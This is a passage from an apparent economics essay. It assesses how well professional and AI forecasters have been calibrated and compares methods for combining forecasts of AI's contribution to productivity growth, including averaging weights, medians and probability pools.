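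AI agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. This puts software past the slow scenario, in which AI handles about half of eight-hour jobs, and on the way to the moderate one, in which it handles almost all jobs of up to five days. The pace has surprised the panel too. In spring 2026 the median expert expected that by the end of the year the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time. Before the survey closed, a model had already reached 3.1 hours.

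The rapid scenario also requires capable robots, and progress in mathematics and software is no evidence about those. As of late 2026, the slow scenario seems to have become very unlikely, and the open question is whether AI that works on a computer will be followed by machines that work in kitchens and factories. Economists who updated on this evidence would move a lot of probability out of the slow scenario, but in the main survey even ruling it out raises the growth forecast only to about 2.8%. To revise their forecasts much more, they would have to change their minds about the economic effects of capable AI.

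### Did forecasters follow the evidence or one another?

The order of events in the 1990s suggests that forecasters followed the evidence. Statisticians revised the productivity data, and CBO and the SPF panel raised their forecasts in the same few years. Both were reading the same government releases, which is enough to explain why their forecasts rose together, even if neither copied the other.

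The recent SPF forecasts do not simply follow AI news, since they fell just after ChatGPT came out. Kishor finds that the panel tracks the recent past, which suggests that the productivity statistics had more influence. That would fit 2023 to 2025, when forecasts across the panel rose by about the same amount, as happens when people all see the same figures.

The forecasts spread out in 2026, whereas copying would have pulled them together. The likeliest explanation is that panelists read the same evidence differently, some treating recent productivity growth as the start of an AI boom and others as a temporary recovery. The quartiles cannot prove this, because the people answering change from year to year. A better test would follow individual panelists to see whether those who raised their forecasts in 2026 were already above the median in 2025. If most were, they were moving further from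 the median.

Even forecasters who care only about evidence will get little of it from national statistics, because productivity growth varies so much from year to year. If it typically strays from its trend by $\sigma$ points, the average of $n$ years has a typical error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. For a rise of $\Delta$ in the trend to be twice that error, and so stand out from chance, the number of years needed is

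$$n = \left(\frac{2\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

If $\sigma$ is one percentage point, an illustrative value, a rise of 0.5 points would take 16 years to detect, and CBO's 0.1 points would take 400. A boom like that of the 1990s, which took growth about 1.2 points above the panel's forecast, would take about three years, if the early figures were right. A jump of ten points would be obvious within a year. National statistics would therefore reveal a take-off quickly but could not settle the argument between the low estimates within a decade. To do that, economists need to compare firms and industries that use AI with those that don't.

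The SPF record is also short. In over thirty years, the panel missed one boom and one slowdown, and its ten-year forecasts overlap so much that they provide few independent cases. The record doesn't show that professional forecasters are always too cautious about technology, since they were too optimistic in 2004. A rising forecast doesn't mean a boom is coming either, because the panel was most hopeful when the previous boom was nearly over.

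The panel's forecast of productivity growth was up to 1.2 percentage points too low in the 1990s and 1.2 points too high in 2004. An error of that size in either direction from the 2026 median would put growth over the next ten years at 0.6% or 3.0% a year. The middle half of the panel's answers runs from 1.45% to 2.15%, which is less than a third of that range.

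## Have forecasters' stated ranges been wide enough?

If the spread between forecasters is a poor measure of uncertainty, a planner could use each forecaster's own range instead. That works only if the forecasters are *well calibrated*, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often things happen. A well-calibrated forecaster's 90% ranges contain the outcome nine times out of ten. Her ranges are too narrow if they contain it only six times out of ten, and too wide if they almost always contain it.

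Economists can use decades of answers to the Survey of Professional Forecasters to test whether stated ranges have been wide enough. Nobody has yet scored forecasters' ranges for AI's effect on growth, and the AI forecasts with known outcomes are mostly about what AI can do and how much AI companies earn.

### Too sure about next year, too unsure about this one

SPF panelists forecast each year's growth and inflation eight times, from the first quarter of the year before to the fourth quarter of the year itself. In *Subjective and Ex Post Forecast Uncertainty*, Clements (2012) turned each panelist's probabilities into a 50% range and a 90% range around the point forecast, and counted how often the actual figures for 1983 to 2010 fell inside each range.

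| When the panelists answered | Growth: 50% ranges | Growth: 90% ranges | Inflation: 50% ranges | Inflation: 90% ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of the year before | 31% | 61% | 37% | 71% |
| Fourth quarter of the year before | 34% | 64% | 46% | 80% |
| First quarter of the same year | 40% | 77% | 57% | 88% |
| Second quarter of the same year | 59% | 90% | 71% | 95% |
| Fourth quarter of the same year | 78% | 95% | 90% | 96% |

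*Share of ranges that contained the actual figure.*

Panelists were much too sure about growth nearly two years ahead, when their 90% ranges contained the actual figure only 61% of the time. By the end of the year their ranges were too wide, especially for inflation. A range can miss because it is too narrow or because it is in the wrong place, so Clements also shifted each panelist's ranges to remove any habitual optimism or pessimism. That raised the hit rate for the earliest growth forecasts only to 65%, so most of the problem was that the ranges were too narrow.

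The excess doubt late in the year has a likely explanation in how statisticians calculate annual growth. They compare average GDP over one year with average GDP over the year before. A rise in GDP in the first quarter lifts all four quarters, while a rise in the fourth quarter lifts only one and counts a quarter as much. Growth during the previous year counts too, because it determines the level from which the new year starts. If growth in each quarter were unpredictable, a forecaster in the second quarter would still face

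$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75^2+0.5^2+0.25^2}{0.25^2+0.5^2+0.75^2+1^2+0.75^2+0.5^2+0.25^2}} \approx 0.56$$

or 56% of the uncertainty at the start of the previous year. In the fourth quarter the figure is 15%. The panel's actual errors for growth shrank about that much, to 18% of their original size, but the uncertainty panelists stated fell only to 46%. Clements suggests that they may not realise how much of the year's result they already know.

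*Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, extends the comparison to 2022 and estimates the panelists' uncertainty differently. It divides each squared error by the variance the panelist stated, so a well-calibrated panel would average one. For forecasts one to two years ahead, the ratio was two to four, which means typical errors were 1.4 to 2 times as large as panelists expected. For forecasts less than a year ahead, it was mostly below one. The margins of error are wide, so the ratio for growth is clearly above one only at the two longest horizons, and the ratio for inflation is never clearly different from one.

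Giordani and Söderlind found panelists too sure about inflation even for the current year. Their data include the oil shocks of the 1970s, while Clements's data start after inflation had begun to calm down. So whether panelists looked overconfident depended partly on which decades the test covered. Don Moore and colleagues found a larger gap in their study of overprecision in the SPF. On average, panelists were 53% confident in their forecasts and were right 23% of the time. Those averages do not separate long horizons from short ones.

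This pattern across horizons also appears outside the SPF. Clements and colleagues cite a study that found four central banks, including the Bank of England and Sweden's Riksbank, were too uncertain in their inflation forecasts at short horizons and too confident at longer ones.

A planner has little reason to trust the most confident panelists over the others. Clements ranked individuals by stated uncertainty and by accuracy and found little relation between the two rankings. For inflation at longer horizons, the more confident panelists were if anything less accurate.

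### Recessions and booms

Clements had hundreds of ranges for each horizon but only 28 years of outcomes, and one recession accounts for much of the overconfidence about growth. In the earliest forecasts, the panel's average forecast typically missed by 1.6 percentage points, while panelists stated an uncertainty of 1.0. Without the surveys from 2007 onwards, the typical miss falls to 1.2 and the stated uncertainty hardly changes, so the ranges were nearly wide enough for ordinary years but far too narrow for a financial crisis.

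Forecasters have missed most recessions. An, Jalles and Loungani, in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (2018), studied forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014, which included 153 recessions. By April of the year before each recession, private forecasters on average had predicted only five of the 153. They kept underestimating how deep a recession would be until the year was almost over, and they also missed strong booms.

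A forecaster who misses a recession is not necessarily badly calibrated. Someone who sees a 15% chance of a recession should still forecast growth, and will be right 85% of the time. The forecaster's range should reflect that risk, but the ranges in the SPF did not widen in advance. Average uncertainty about growth doubled in 2020, after the pandemic had struck.

Soll, Palley and colleagues suggest in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that people give ranges that are too narrow because they know they may misunderstand a problem but don't know how much to widen the range to reflect that doubt. An economist's range may therefore cover the ordinary ups and downs of growth within her own model but leave out the chance that another economist's model is right, which is a large part of the uncertainty in AI forecasting.

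Forecasters can build ranges from past errors instead of relying on their own sense of how uncertain they are. Clements and colleagues report that the probabilities given by panelists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters were generally no more informative than ranges made this way. This method can't be used for AI's contribution to growth because there are no past errors to draw on.

### AI forecasts with known outcomes

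The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts predicted developments in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Of the 172 questions, 38 have been resolved. Four of these concern AI's results on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. On average, superforecasters had assigned a probability of 9.7% to the results AI achieved, and AI experts had assigned 24.6%.

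If the four results had been unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would have put the chance of all four happening at about one in 32,000. But one surge in AI's abilities produced all four, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. The forecasters were too optimistic about at least one other new technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

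Epoch AI helped score a survey of 421 people, mostly recruited through the newsletter and social media account of the website AI Digest, who predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were not typical forecasters. Their predictions were good for benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI's abilities, but they underestimated revenue by almost half. Part of that error came from the survey form, which gave an outdated starting figure. The bolder respondents expected revenue to triple, but tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would still have given a forecast of only $19 billion. Revenue actually grew almost fivefold, to $30 billion.

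Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

| Question | Who forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
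|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance | Happened |
| The same | AI experts, 2022 | 8.6% chance | Happened |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 60% | 72.6% |
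| Cybench (cybersecurity contests), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 62% | 82% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

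*Percentages other than the two chances are benchmark scores. Revenue is at an annual rate. The AI Digest forecasts are medians.*

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected it to take until about 2054 for AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

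He attributes his errors partly to the trend he chose. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether it would stay fast or return to its earlier pace, so he often forecast a value halfway between the two. That was reasonable, but his forecasts were too low because the faster trend continued.

The clearest exception to the pattern is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that describes a rapid take-off to superhuman AI. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, which they later raised to 75%. They had expected 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. Even they underestimated revenue. Their scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

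Nearly all of these are tests of central forecasts. The best evidence on ranges comes from Carlini (2025), who asked readers of his website for 90% ranges on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. One asked what share of human contestants the best AI would beat in a programming contest. The ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them can contain the result, whatever it is, though a range of 0% to 100% would have been certain to contain it. Carlini found similar overconfidence across the questions, both among people who expected AI to transform the world and among people who thought it a fad. His readers are not professional forecasters, but this kind of test can show that ranges are too narrow before the outcome is known.

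Todd's own ranges have a similar record, but the sample is tiny. Of five forecasts he made for an expert panel, the outcome fell within his range or was on course to in three, and AI went far beyond his range in the other two.

### From benchmarks to GDP

These scores don't test forecasts of GDP, and they are relevant to those forecasts only under assumptions that economists dispute. A benchmark measures what AI can do, while GDP also depends on how many firms use it, for which tasks, and what people still have to do themselves. The economists in the Karger survey expected even rapid AI progress to add less than a percentage point to growth by 2030. If they are right, underestimating AI's progress barely affects their growth forecasts, but benchmark scores can't show whether they are right.

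Revenue is more closely related to GDP, but it is still small. The $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in July 2026 equals about 0.3% of US GDP, and some of it came from customers abroad. Revenue could differ from forecasts by half that amount without visibly affecting growth. But the revenue shows that customers are paying for AI much sooner than most forecasters expected, which is some evidence against the slowest adoption assumptions.

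The cautious forecasters have been right about GDP so far. Todd and most others expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and none has appeared. This only weakly supports low long-run estimates, because many people who expect very fast growth later didn't expect it by 2026 either.

The 2022 tournament also gives a reason to take trend-based growth forecasts seriously. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen. US growth also moves slowly, but both rules will miss any sudden break from the past, such as the one the take-off models predict.

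Adopting the long-run views of the people with the best short-run scores would not help much either. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the risk of global catastrophes by 2100. It did not test long-run growth forecasts, but there is no obvious reason to expect a different result for them.

### Widening the economists' range

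The typical economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues gave an 80% chance that growth up to 2030 would average between 1% and 4% a year. In a bell curve, the middle 80% extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of the centre, so the implied standard deviation is

$$\frac{1.5}{1.28} \approx 1.2$$

percentage points. Suppose that ranges like this one contain the outcome only half the time. Then 1% to 4% is really a 50% range, which extends only 0.67 standard deviations either side, and the right figure is

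$$\frac{1.5}{0.67} \approx 2.2$$

The assumption that 80% ranges contain half of outcomes matches the SPF's record for growth nearly two years ahead. Its 90% ranges contained 61% of outcomes, so they needed to be 1.9 times as wide. An 80% range that is too narrow by the same factor would contain about half of outcomes. One year ahead, the 90% ranges contained 77% of outcomes and needed to be about 1.4 times as wide.

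| How often the 80% ranges are right | Standard deviation | Corrected 80% range | Chance of growth above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, as stated | 1.2 | 1.0% to 4.0% | 2% |
| 65%, as in the SPF one year ahead | 1.6 | 0.4% to 4.6% | 6% |
| 50%, as in the SPF two years ahead | 2.2 | −0.4% to 5.4% | 13% |

*Each row assumes a bell curve centred on the median forecast of 2.5%.*

The correction makes disagreement an even worse guide to uncertainty. Differences between economists accounted for about 16% of the variance in the survey's growth forecasts. If each economist's stated range should be 1.9 times as wide, that share falls to about 5%.

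The largest correction probably overstates the chance of slow growth. It implies a 13% chance that the US economy will shrink over the five years, and the economy has not shrunk over a five-year period since the aftermath of the Second World War. The SPF tests also cover growth in single years, and a bad year partly averages out over five. About a fifth of the forecast period had already passed when the economists answered, and SPF panelists tend to be too unsure about periods that are partly over.

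Those arguments are weaker for fast growth, because past recessions and recoveries are a poor guide to how strongly very capable AI would affect output. If overconfidence keeps growing with the horizon, as it does over the two years that the SPF tests cover, the forecasts for the late 2040s need a larger correction than those for 2030.

Even the widest row, a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, gives a take-off to growth of 10% or more a chance of about one in 2,700. A planner who thinks the chance is one in a hundred has to add the extra probability on the high side alone, because widening the curve enough to reach that figure would also make a long depression look likely.

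## How should several forecasts be combined into one?

Past records give a planner little help in picking the best forecaster. In Clements's study of the SPF, the panelists who stated the least uncertainty were no more accurate than the others. In the European survey, according to Central Banking's *ECB paper looks at professional inflation forecasters*, the economist Aidan Meyler found no forecaster who was consistently better or worse than the rest over 20 years. Averaging the forecasts avoids having to choose one, and the average is often more accurate than most of the individual forecasts.

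### Why averaging reduces error

In an earlier example, Anna forecast 2.5% growth, Ben forecast 1.5%, and a banking crisis cut growth to −1%. Their squared errors are 12.25 and 6.25, or 9.25 on average. The average of their forecasts is 2%, and its squared error is 9. The difference of 0.25 is the variance of the two forecasts, and the same relation holds for any number of forecasts and any outcome:

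$$(\bar F - A)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (F_i - A)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (F_i - \bar F)^2$$

The squared error of the average forecast is therefore never larger than the forecasters' average squared error, and the difference grows as they disagree more. Averaging helped little here because most of the error came from a shock common to all the forecasts, which doesn't cancel. An individual forecast can also beat the average, as Ben's did by being closer to −1%.

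### Weights for two forecasts

J. M. Bates and Clive Granger asked in 1969 how much weight each of two forecasts should get. Suppose both are right on average, their typical errors are $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$. If the first forecast gets a weight of $w$ and the second gets the rest, the error variance of the combination is

$$w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

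which is smallest when

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Take one forecast that typically misses by one percentage point and another that typically misses by two.

| Correlation between errors | Best weight on the better forecast | Typical error with best weights | Typical error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.12 |
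| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | 0.89 | 1.43 |

Suppose one forecast's typical error is twice another's. If their errors are unrelated, combining the two with the best weights gives a typical error of 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the better forecast alone. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the worse forecast adds nothing. At 0.8, its best weight is negative. The two forecasts then tend to be wrong in the same direction, with the worse one further out, so when the worse forecast is the higher of the two, both are probably too high. *The forecast combination puzzle*, by Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, shows that the worse forecast's best weight turns negative once the correlation exceeds the smaller typical error divided by the larger.

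### Why equal weights are hard to beat

To use the formula, a planner needs the typical errors and their correlation, which can be learned only from past forecasts. Weights estimated this way often do worse than a plain average, a result economists call the forecast combination puzzle. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, traced it to errors in estimating the weights.

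Suppose two forecasts typically miss by 1.0 and 1.2 points and their errors are unrelated. The best weight on the better one is 0.59, and the combination then has an error variance of 0.590. With equal weights the variance is 0.610, so perfect weights would gain only 0.02. But an estimated weight is itself uncertain. In the simplest case that Claeskens and colleagues analyse, this adds

$$\text{Var}(w)\times\text{Var}(F_1 - F_2)$$

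to the error variance. If the planner estimates the weight from $T$ past outcomes, the addition is about $0.59/T$. The estimated weight therefore beats the plain average only after about 30 outcomes. For forecasts of the next quarter, that takes under eight years, but 30 separate ten-year forecasts would take three centuries.

Smith and Wallis also recommended that anyone who estimates weights base them only on each forecaster's accuracy and ignore the correlations between forecasters' errors. Including the correlations means estimating more numbers, and it can produce extreme weights.

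Tests on real forecasts mostly favour the plain average. In *Combining expert forecasts*, Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013) tried many schemes on the European Central Bank's survey, including trimmed means and weights based on past performance. Few beat equal weights for GDP growth and unemployment. More did for inflation, but with so many schemes, some would beat equal weights by chance, and they warned against assuming that the gains would last. In *Forecast combinations*, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) report that a simple average outperformed the individual methods in the first of a series of forecasting competitions, which covered 1,001 data series. In the fourth, held decades later with machine-learning entries, an equal-weight combination still came third on yearly data.

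*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that when estimated and simple weights combine the same forecasts, standard tests generally cannot detect a difference in accuracy, because noise in the forecasts is much larger than the effect of the weights.

Some of the improvements that work are simple. Diebold and colleagues found in 2023 that a plain average of a small, well-chosen group did as well as or better than more complex weights, as Wu and Griffin (2026) report in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) finds that adding about half of the previous error back to the SPF's average forecast often improves accuracy materially. Both methods need a record of outcomes, so neither works for forecasts of AI's contribution to growth.

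### When equal weights fail

Equal weights work badly when one forecast is much worse than the others. If two forecasts have unrelated errors, their plain average is more accurate than the better forecast only if the worse one's typical error is less than about 1.7 times the better one's. In the table above it is twice as large, and the plain average is less accurate than the better forecast at every correlation shown.

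Plain averages also work badly when some forecasts are near-copies. Wang and colleagues note that combining is unlikely to help if all the forecasts come from similar methods and the same information. If only some do, a plain average gives a method more weight each time somebody reuses it. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that when all forecasters are expected to be equally accurate, the best weights maximize the expected disagreement within the combination. The paper calls equal expected accuracy a plausible default when nobody knows who is better. Two near-copies hardly disagree with each other, so together they should get roughly the weight that one would get alone.

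A subtler failure comes from information that everybody has. In the earlier example of the lagging average, growth was heading from 2% to 4%, and each forecaster sensibly went halfway from the public 2% to a private estimate. The average forecast came out at 3%. But the average of many private estimates is much more reliable than any single one, and someone who could see all of them would put nearly all the weight there. Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts*, shows how to undo the damage. If the public forecast $z$ and each private estimate are equally reliable, the best combination of $N$ forecasts is

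$$k\bar F + (1-k)\,z, \qquad k = \frac{2N}{N+1}$$

With nine forecasters, $k$ is 1.8 and the combined forecast is 1.8 × 3 − 0.8 × 2, or 3.8%, which is above the 3% average and further from the 2% that everyone already knew. Wallis cites a study by Christopher Crowe, who applied a related correction to growth forecasts for 38 countries and found that it would have reduced errors in 2007 and 2008 by about 5%. That is a much smaller improvement than in the example, probably because real forecasters have much less private information.

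Applying this correction to AI forecasts would be risky. It assumes the economists have independent reasons for forecasting more than the official 2%, so it would push their 2.5% even higher. If most of them read the same few studies, the correction would exaggerate any mistake they share.

### Mean, median or trimmed mean

The weights discussed so far are for an average, but the list of published AI estimates is so skewed that averaging may be the wrong way to combine them. The table uses the fourteen figures in Cunningham's list as published, with each range replaced by its midpoint. A *trimmed mean* is the average after dropping equal numbers of the highest and lowest values.

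| Points a year | All fourteen estimates | Without the two take-off models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.2 | 0.89 |
| Mean after dropping one at each end | 2.4 | 0.78 |
| Mean after dropping two at each end | 1.05 | 0.64 |
| Median | 0.70 | 0.49 |

The mean of 4.2 is not representative of any of the estimates, because twelve are below 3 and the other two are at least 18. The mean also depends heavily on a single model. If GATE had yielded 300% instead of 30%, the mean would be 23, and the median would still be 0.70.

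Wang and colleagues report no consensus on whether the mean or the median is more accurate in ordinary forecasting. Some studies favoured the mean, others favoured the median, and one found no significant difference. Trimmed means looked like a good option when forecasts varied a lot. In an early use of the median, Francis Galton collected 787 guesses of an ox's weight from a 1906 competition and found that the middle guess was within nine pounds of the true weight.

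But the guesses about the ox were all estimates of the same number, made by people looking at the same animal. The median works well when extreme values are likely to be mistakes. If an extreme value reflects a real possibility, using the median discards information, because a forecast of 18 counts for no more than a forecast of 1. The median is therefore a sensible summary of competing estimates of one quantity, but a poor summary of the risks around it.

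### Combining whole distributions

There are two common ways to average probability forecasts. A *linear pool* averages the probabilities that forecasters give of growth falling below a particular rate, and does this for every rate. *Quantile averaging* takes the mean of the forecasters' 10th percentiles to get a combined 10th percentile, and does the same for every other percentile.

Suppose one forecaster's probabilities follow a bell curve centred on 2% growth with a standard deviation of 1, and another's follow one centred on 6% with a standard deviation of 2. Both methods give a distribution with a mean of 4%. For two bell curves, the quantile average is a bell curve whose standard deviation is the average of theirs, or 1.5. By the formula for pooled forecasts given earlier, the pool's variance is

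$$\frac{1^2+2^2}{2} + \frac{(2-4)^2+(6-4)^2}{2} = 2.5 + 4 = 6.5$$

Its standard deviation is therefore about 2.5.

Wallis also discusses the *logarithmic pool*, which multiplies the forecasters' probability densities instead of adding them. With equal weights, it favours more certain forecasters.

| | Mean | Standard deviation | 10th to 90th percentile | Chance of growth above 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
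| First forecaster | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 to 3.3 | Almost none |
| Second forecaster | 6.0 | 2.0 | 3.4 to 8.6 | 16% |
| Linear pool | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.1 to 7.7 | 8% |
| Quantile average | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.1 to 5.9 | 0.4% |
| Logarithmic pool | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 to 4.4 | Almost none |

For a planner who worries about growth above 8%, the choice of method changes the risk twentyfold, although nobody has changed their mind.

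The logarithmic pool is the least suitable of these for AI. It moves toward the most confident forecaster, and confidence has been a poor guide to accuracy. It also gives zero probability to any outcome that even one forecaster has ruled out. Kenny and Kostka found that events to which forecasters in the European survey had given zero probability occurred frequently.

### Is the linear pool too wide?

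Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that averaging the probabilities of well-calibrated forecasters who differ from one another always gives a miscalibrated forecast. Suppose a recession has a 50% chance, and two forecasters each have an independent piece of evidence that is right 80% of the time. Each announces either 80% or 20%, and each is well calibrated. When both announce 80%, a recession follows 94% of the time, so their average of 80% is too cautious.

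Pooling distributions has the same problem. If each forecast's range is already the right width and the central forecasts differ, the pooled range is too wide.

*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) showed that averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles produce combined forecasts with the same mean, but that the quantile average always has the smaller variance. The paper then compared the two methods on forecasts of GDP growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The quantile average did better when the probability average was too wide, as one would expect, but also when the probability average was too narrow.

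That result does not seem to carry over to every kind of question. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* examines 49 studies in which experts gave ranges for uncertain quantities. Averaging quantiles gave the most precise answers but lost accuracy, and in 28 of the studies a statistical test would reject the average as inaccurate. The likely reason, given in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023), is that if each forecaster's range is too narrow, the average of their ranges is too. That paper proposes methods between averaging quantiles and averaging probabilities, and advises choosing a method empirically for each application.

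A linear pool can make up for overconfidence because it adds the forecasters' disagreement to their stated uncertainty, and in the earlier test on American inflation its bands were about the right width. But their disagreement need not equal the uncertainty they left out. The pool will be too wide if forecasters are well calibrated and far apart, and too narrow if they are overconfident and close together.

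With enough past outcomes, a statistician can correct a combined forecast that is too narrow or too wide. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, describe pools with an extra setting, fitted to past data, that makes this adjustment. Wu and Griffin let the correction change over time, and for exchange rates and US inflation it improved accuracy most when the original pool was badly calibrated. Without a record of outcomes, the planner can't fit a correction and has to ask why the forecasters differ.

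Quantile averaging is better when forecasters hold much the same view and differ because each estimates it with some noise, since it cancels the noise in both the centre and the width. The pool is better when they hold rival theories and at most one is right. In the example above, growth will be near 2% under one theory and near 6% under the other. The quantile average has a single peak at 4%, as if the truth probably lay between them. The pool has a peak at 2%, a lower one at 6% and a dip between, which is what a planner who cannot choose between the theories should believe. Estimates of AI's economic effects differ in both ways. Economists who use one formula with slightly different inputs differ by noise, while those who disagree about whether machines can ever do all the work hold rival theories.

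Karger and colleagues used both approaches in their survey. For the headline range of 1.0% to 4.0% for growth up to 2030, they took the median of the economists' 10th percentiles and the median of their 90th percentiles. They regard each economist's percentile as a noisy estimate and use the median to remove the noise. This method is closely related to quantile averaging. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* finds that combining by medians gives better calibration than a linear pool if the experts are independent and well calibrated, which is a demanding condition.

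To study disagreement, they used a linear pool, because methods designed for accuracy remove the differences between forecasters. The pool's 80% range ran from 0.7% to 4.6%, about a quarter wider than the headline range. The gap is small because the economists mostly agree. In the rapid scenario for the late 2040s, where they agree less, the 90th percentile is 7.0% by the headline method and 8.4% in the pool. Published ranges can therefore differ because of how the forecasts were combined, so readers should check the method before comparing them.

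### Averaging growth rates or averaging economies

Suppose one forecaster expects growth of 2% a year for ten years and another expects 10%. At the average rate of 6%, an economy that starts at 100 would reach 179. But the forecasters expect it to reach 122 and 259, which average 191. Reaching 191 would take growth of about 6.7% a year.

Averaging the final sizes of the economy gives a higher growth rate than averaging the growth rates. Growth compounds, so a high rate adds more to the final size than a low rate takes away. The gap widens with the distance between the forecasts and with time. For forecasts of 2% and 30% a year, averaging the rates gives 16%, while averaging the sizes implies 22%. For 2% and 10% over 25 years, the results are 6% and 7.6%. The choice of method doesn't matter for total growth of 2.1% and 3.5%, the ends of the main range of US estimates, because both methods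 give about 2.8%.

The right average depends on the planner's purpose. A finance ministry whose revenue rises in proportion to GDP should average the forecast levels of GDP. Someone who cares about living standards might prefer to average the growth rates, because an extra thousand dollars matters less to rich people. Using the median mostly avoids this choice, because the forecaster with the middle growth rate also has the middle level of GDP. With an odd number of forecasts, the median is the same either way.

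### A procedure applied to the published estimates

The aim is to forecast how much AI will add to annual growth in output per hour in rich countries over about ten years. The starting point is Cunningham's list as published, which has a mean of 4.2 percentage points and a median of 0.70.

Putting the forecasts in the same unit requires multiplying the TFP estimates by 1.5 and subtracting the ordinary growth rate from the forecasts of the two take-off models. Cunningham gives no unit for Tytell's (2024) estimate of 0.2 to 0.9, so it stays as it is. After these conversions, the mean falls to 3.9 and the median rises to 0.75.

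This step removes the what-if results, starting with the two take-off models. It also removes the illustration by Baily and colleagues and the BIS simulation, because both start from an assumed gain. The mean drops from 3.9 to 0.59 and the median from 0.75 to 0.50. No later step changes the centre nearly as much.

**Group the estimates that share inputs, and take each group's median.** The ten that remain fall into six groups.

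| Group | Estimates, in points a year | Group median |
|---|---|---|
| Used the 23% profitable share | Acemoglu 0.1, Penn Wharton 0.15, IMF 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Used Acemoglu's formula with mostly new inputs | ECB 0.44, Aghion and Bunel 1.0 | 0.72 |
| OECD team | 0.65 in 2024, 0.85 in 2025 | 0.75 |
| McKinsey | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Tytell | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | 1.5 |

*Ranges are replaced by their midpoints.*

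The groups have a mean of 0.67 and a median of 0.64. Both are higher than before because the three estimates built on the 23% figure now count as one. The earlier formula for the effective number of forecasts is the reason for grouping them, and the following table shows how much the result depends on how the planner groups the forecasts.

| Choice | Mean of the groups | Median of the groups |
|---|---|---|
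| Groups as above | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Put everyone who used Acemoglu's formula in one group | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Leave out Tytell, whose method is unknown | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Leave out Goldman Sachs, whose decade starts only after wide adoption | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Keep BIS and Baily and colleagues, in a group with Goldman Sachs | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Keep the two take-off models as a seventh group | 3.6 | 0.72 |

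With the take-off models out, every reasonable choice gives a centre between 0.5 and 0.84.

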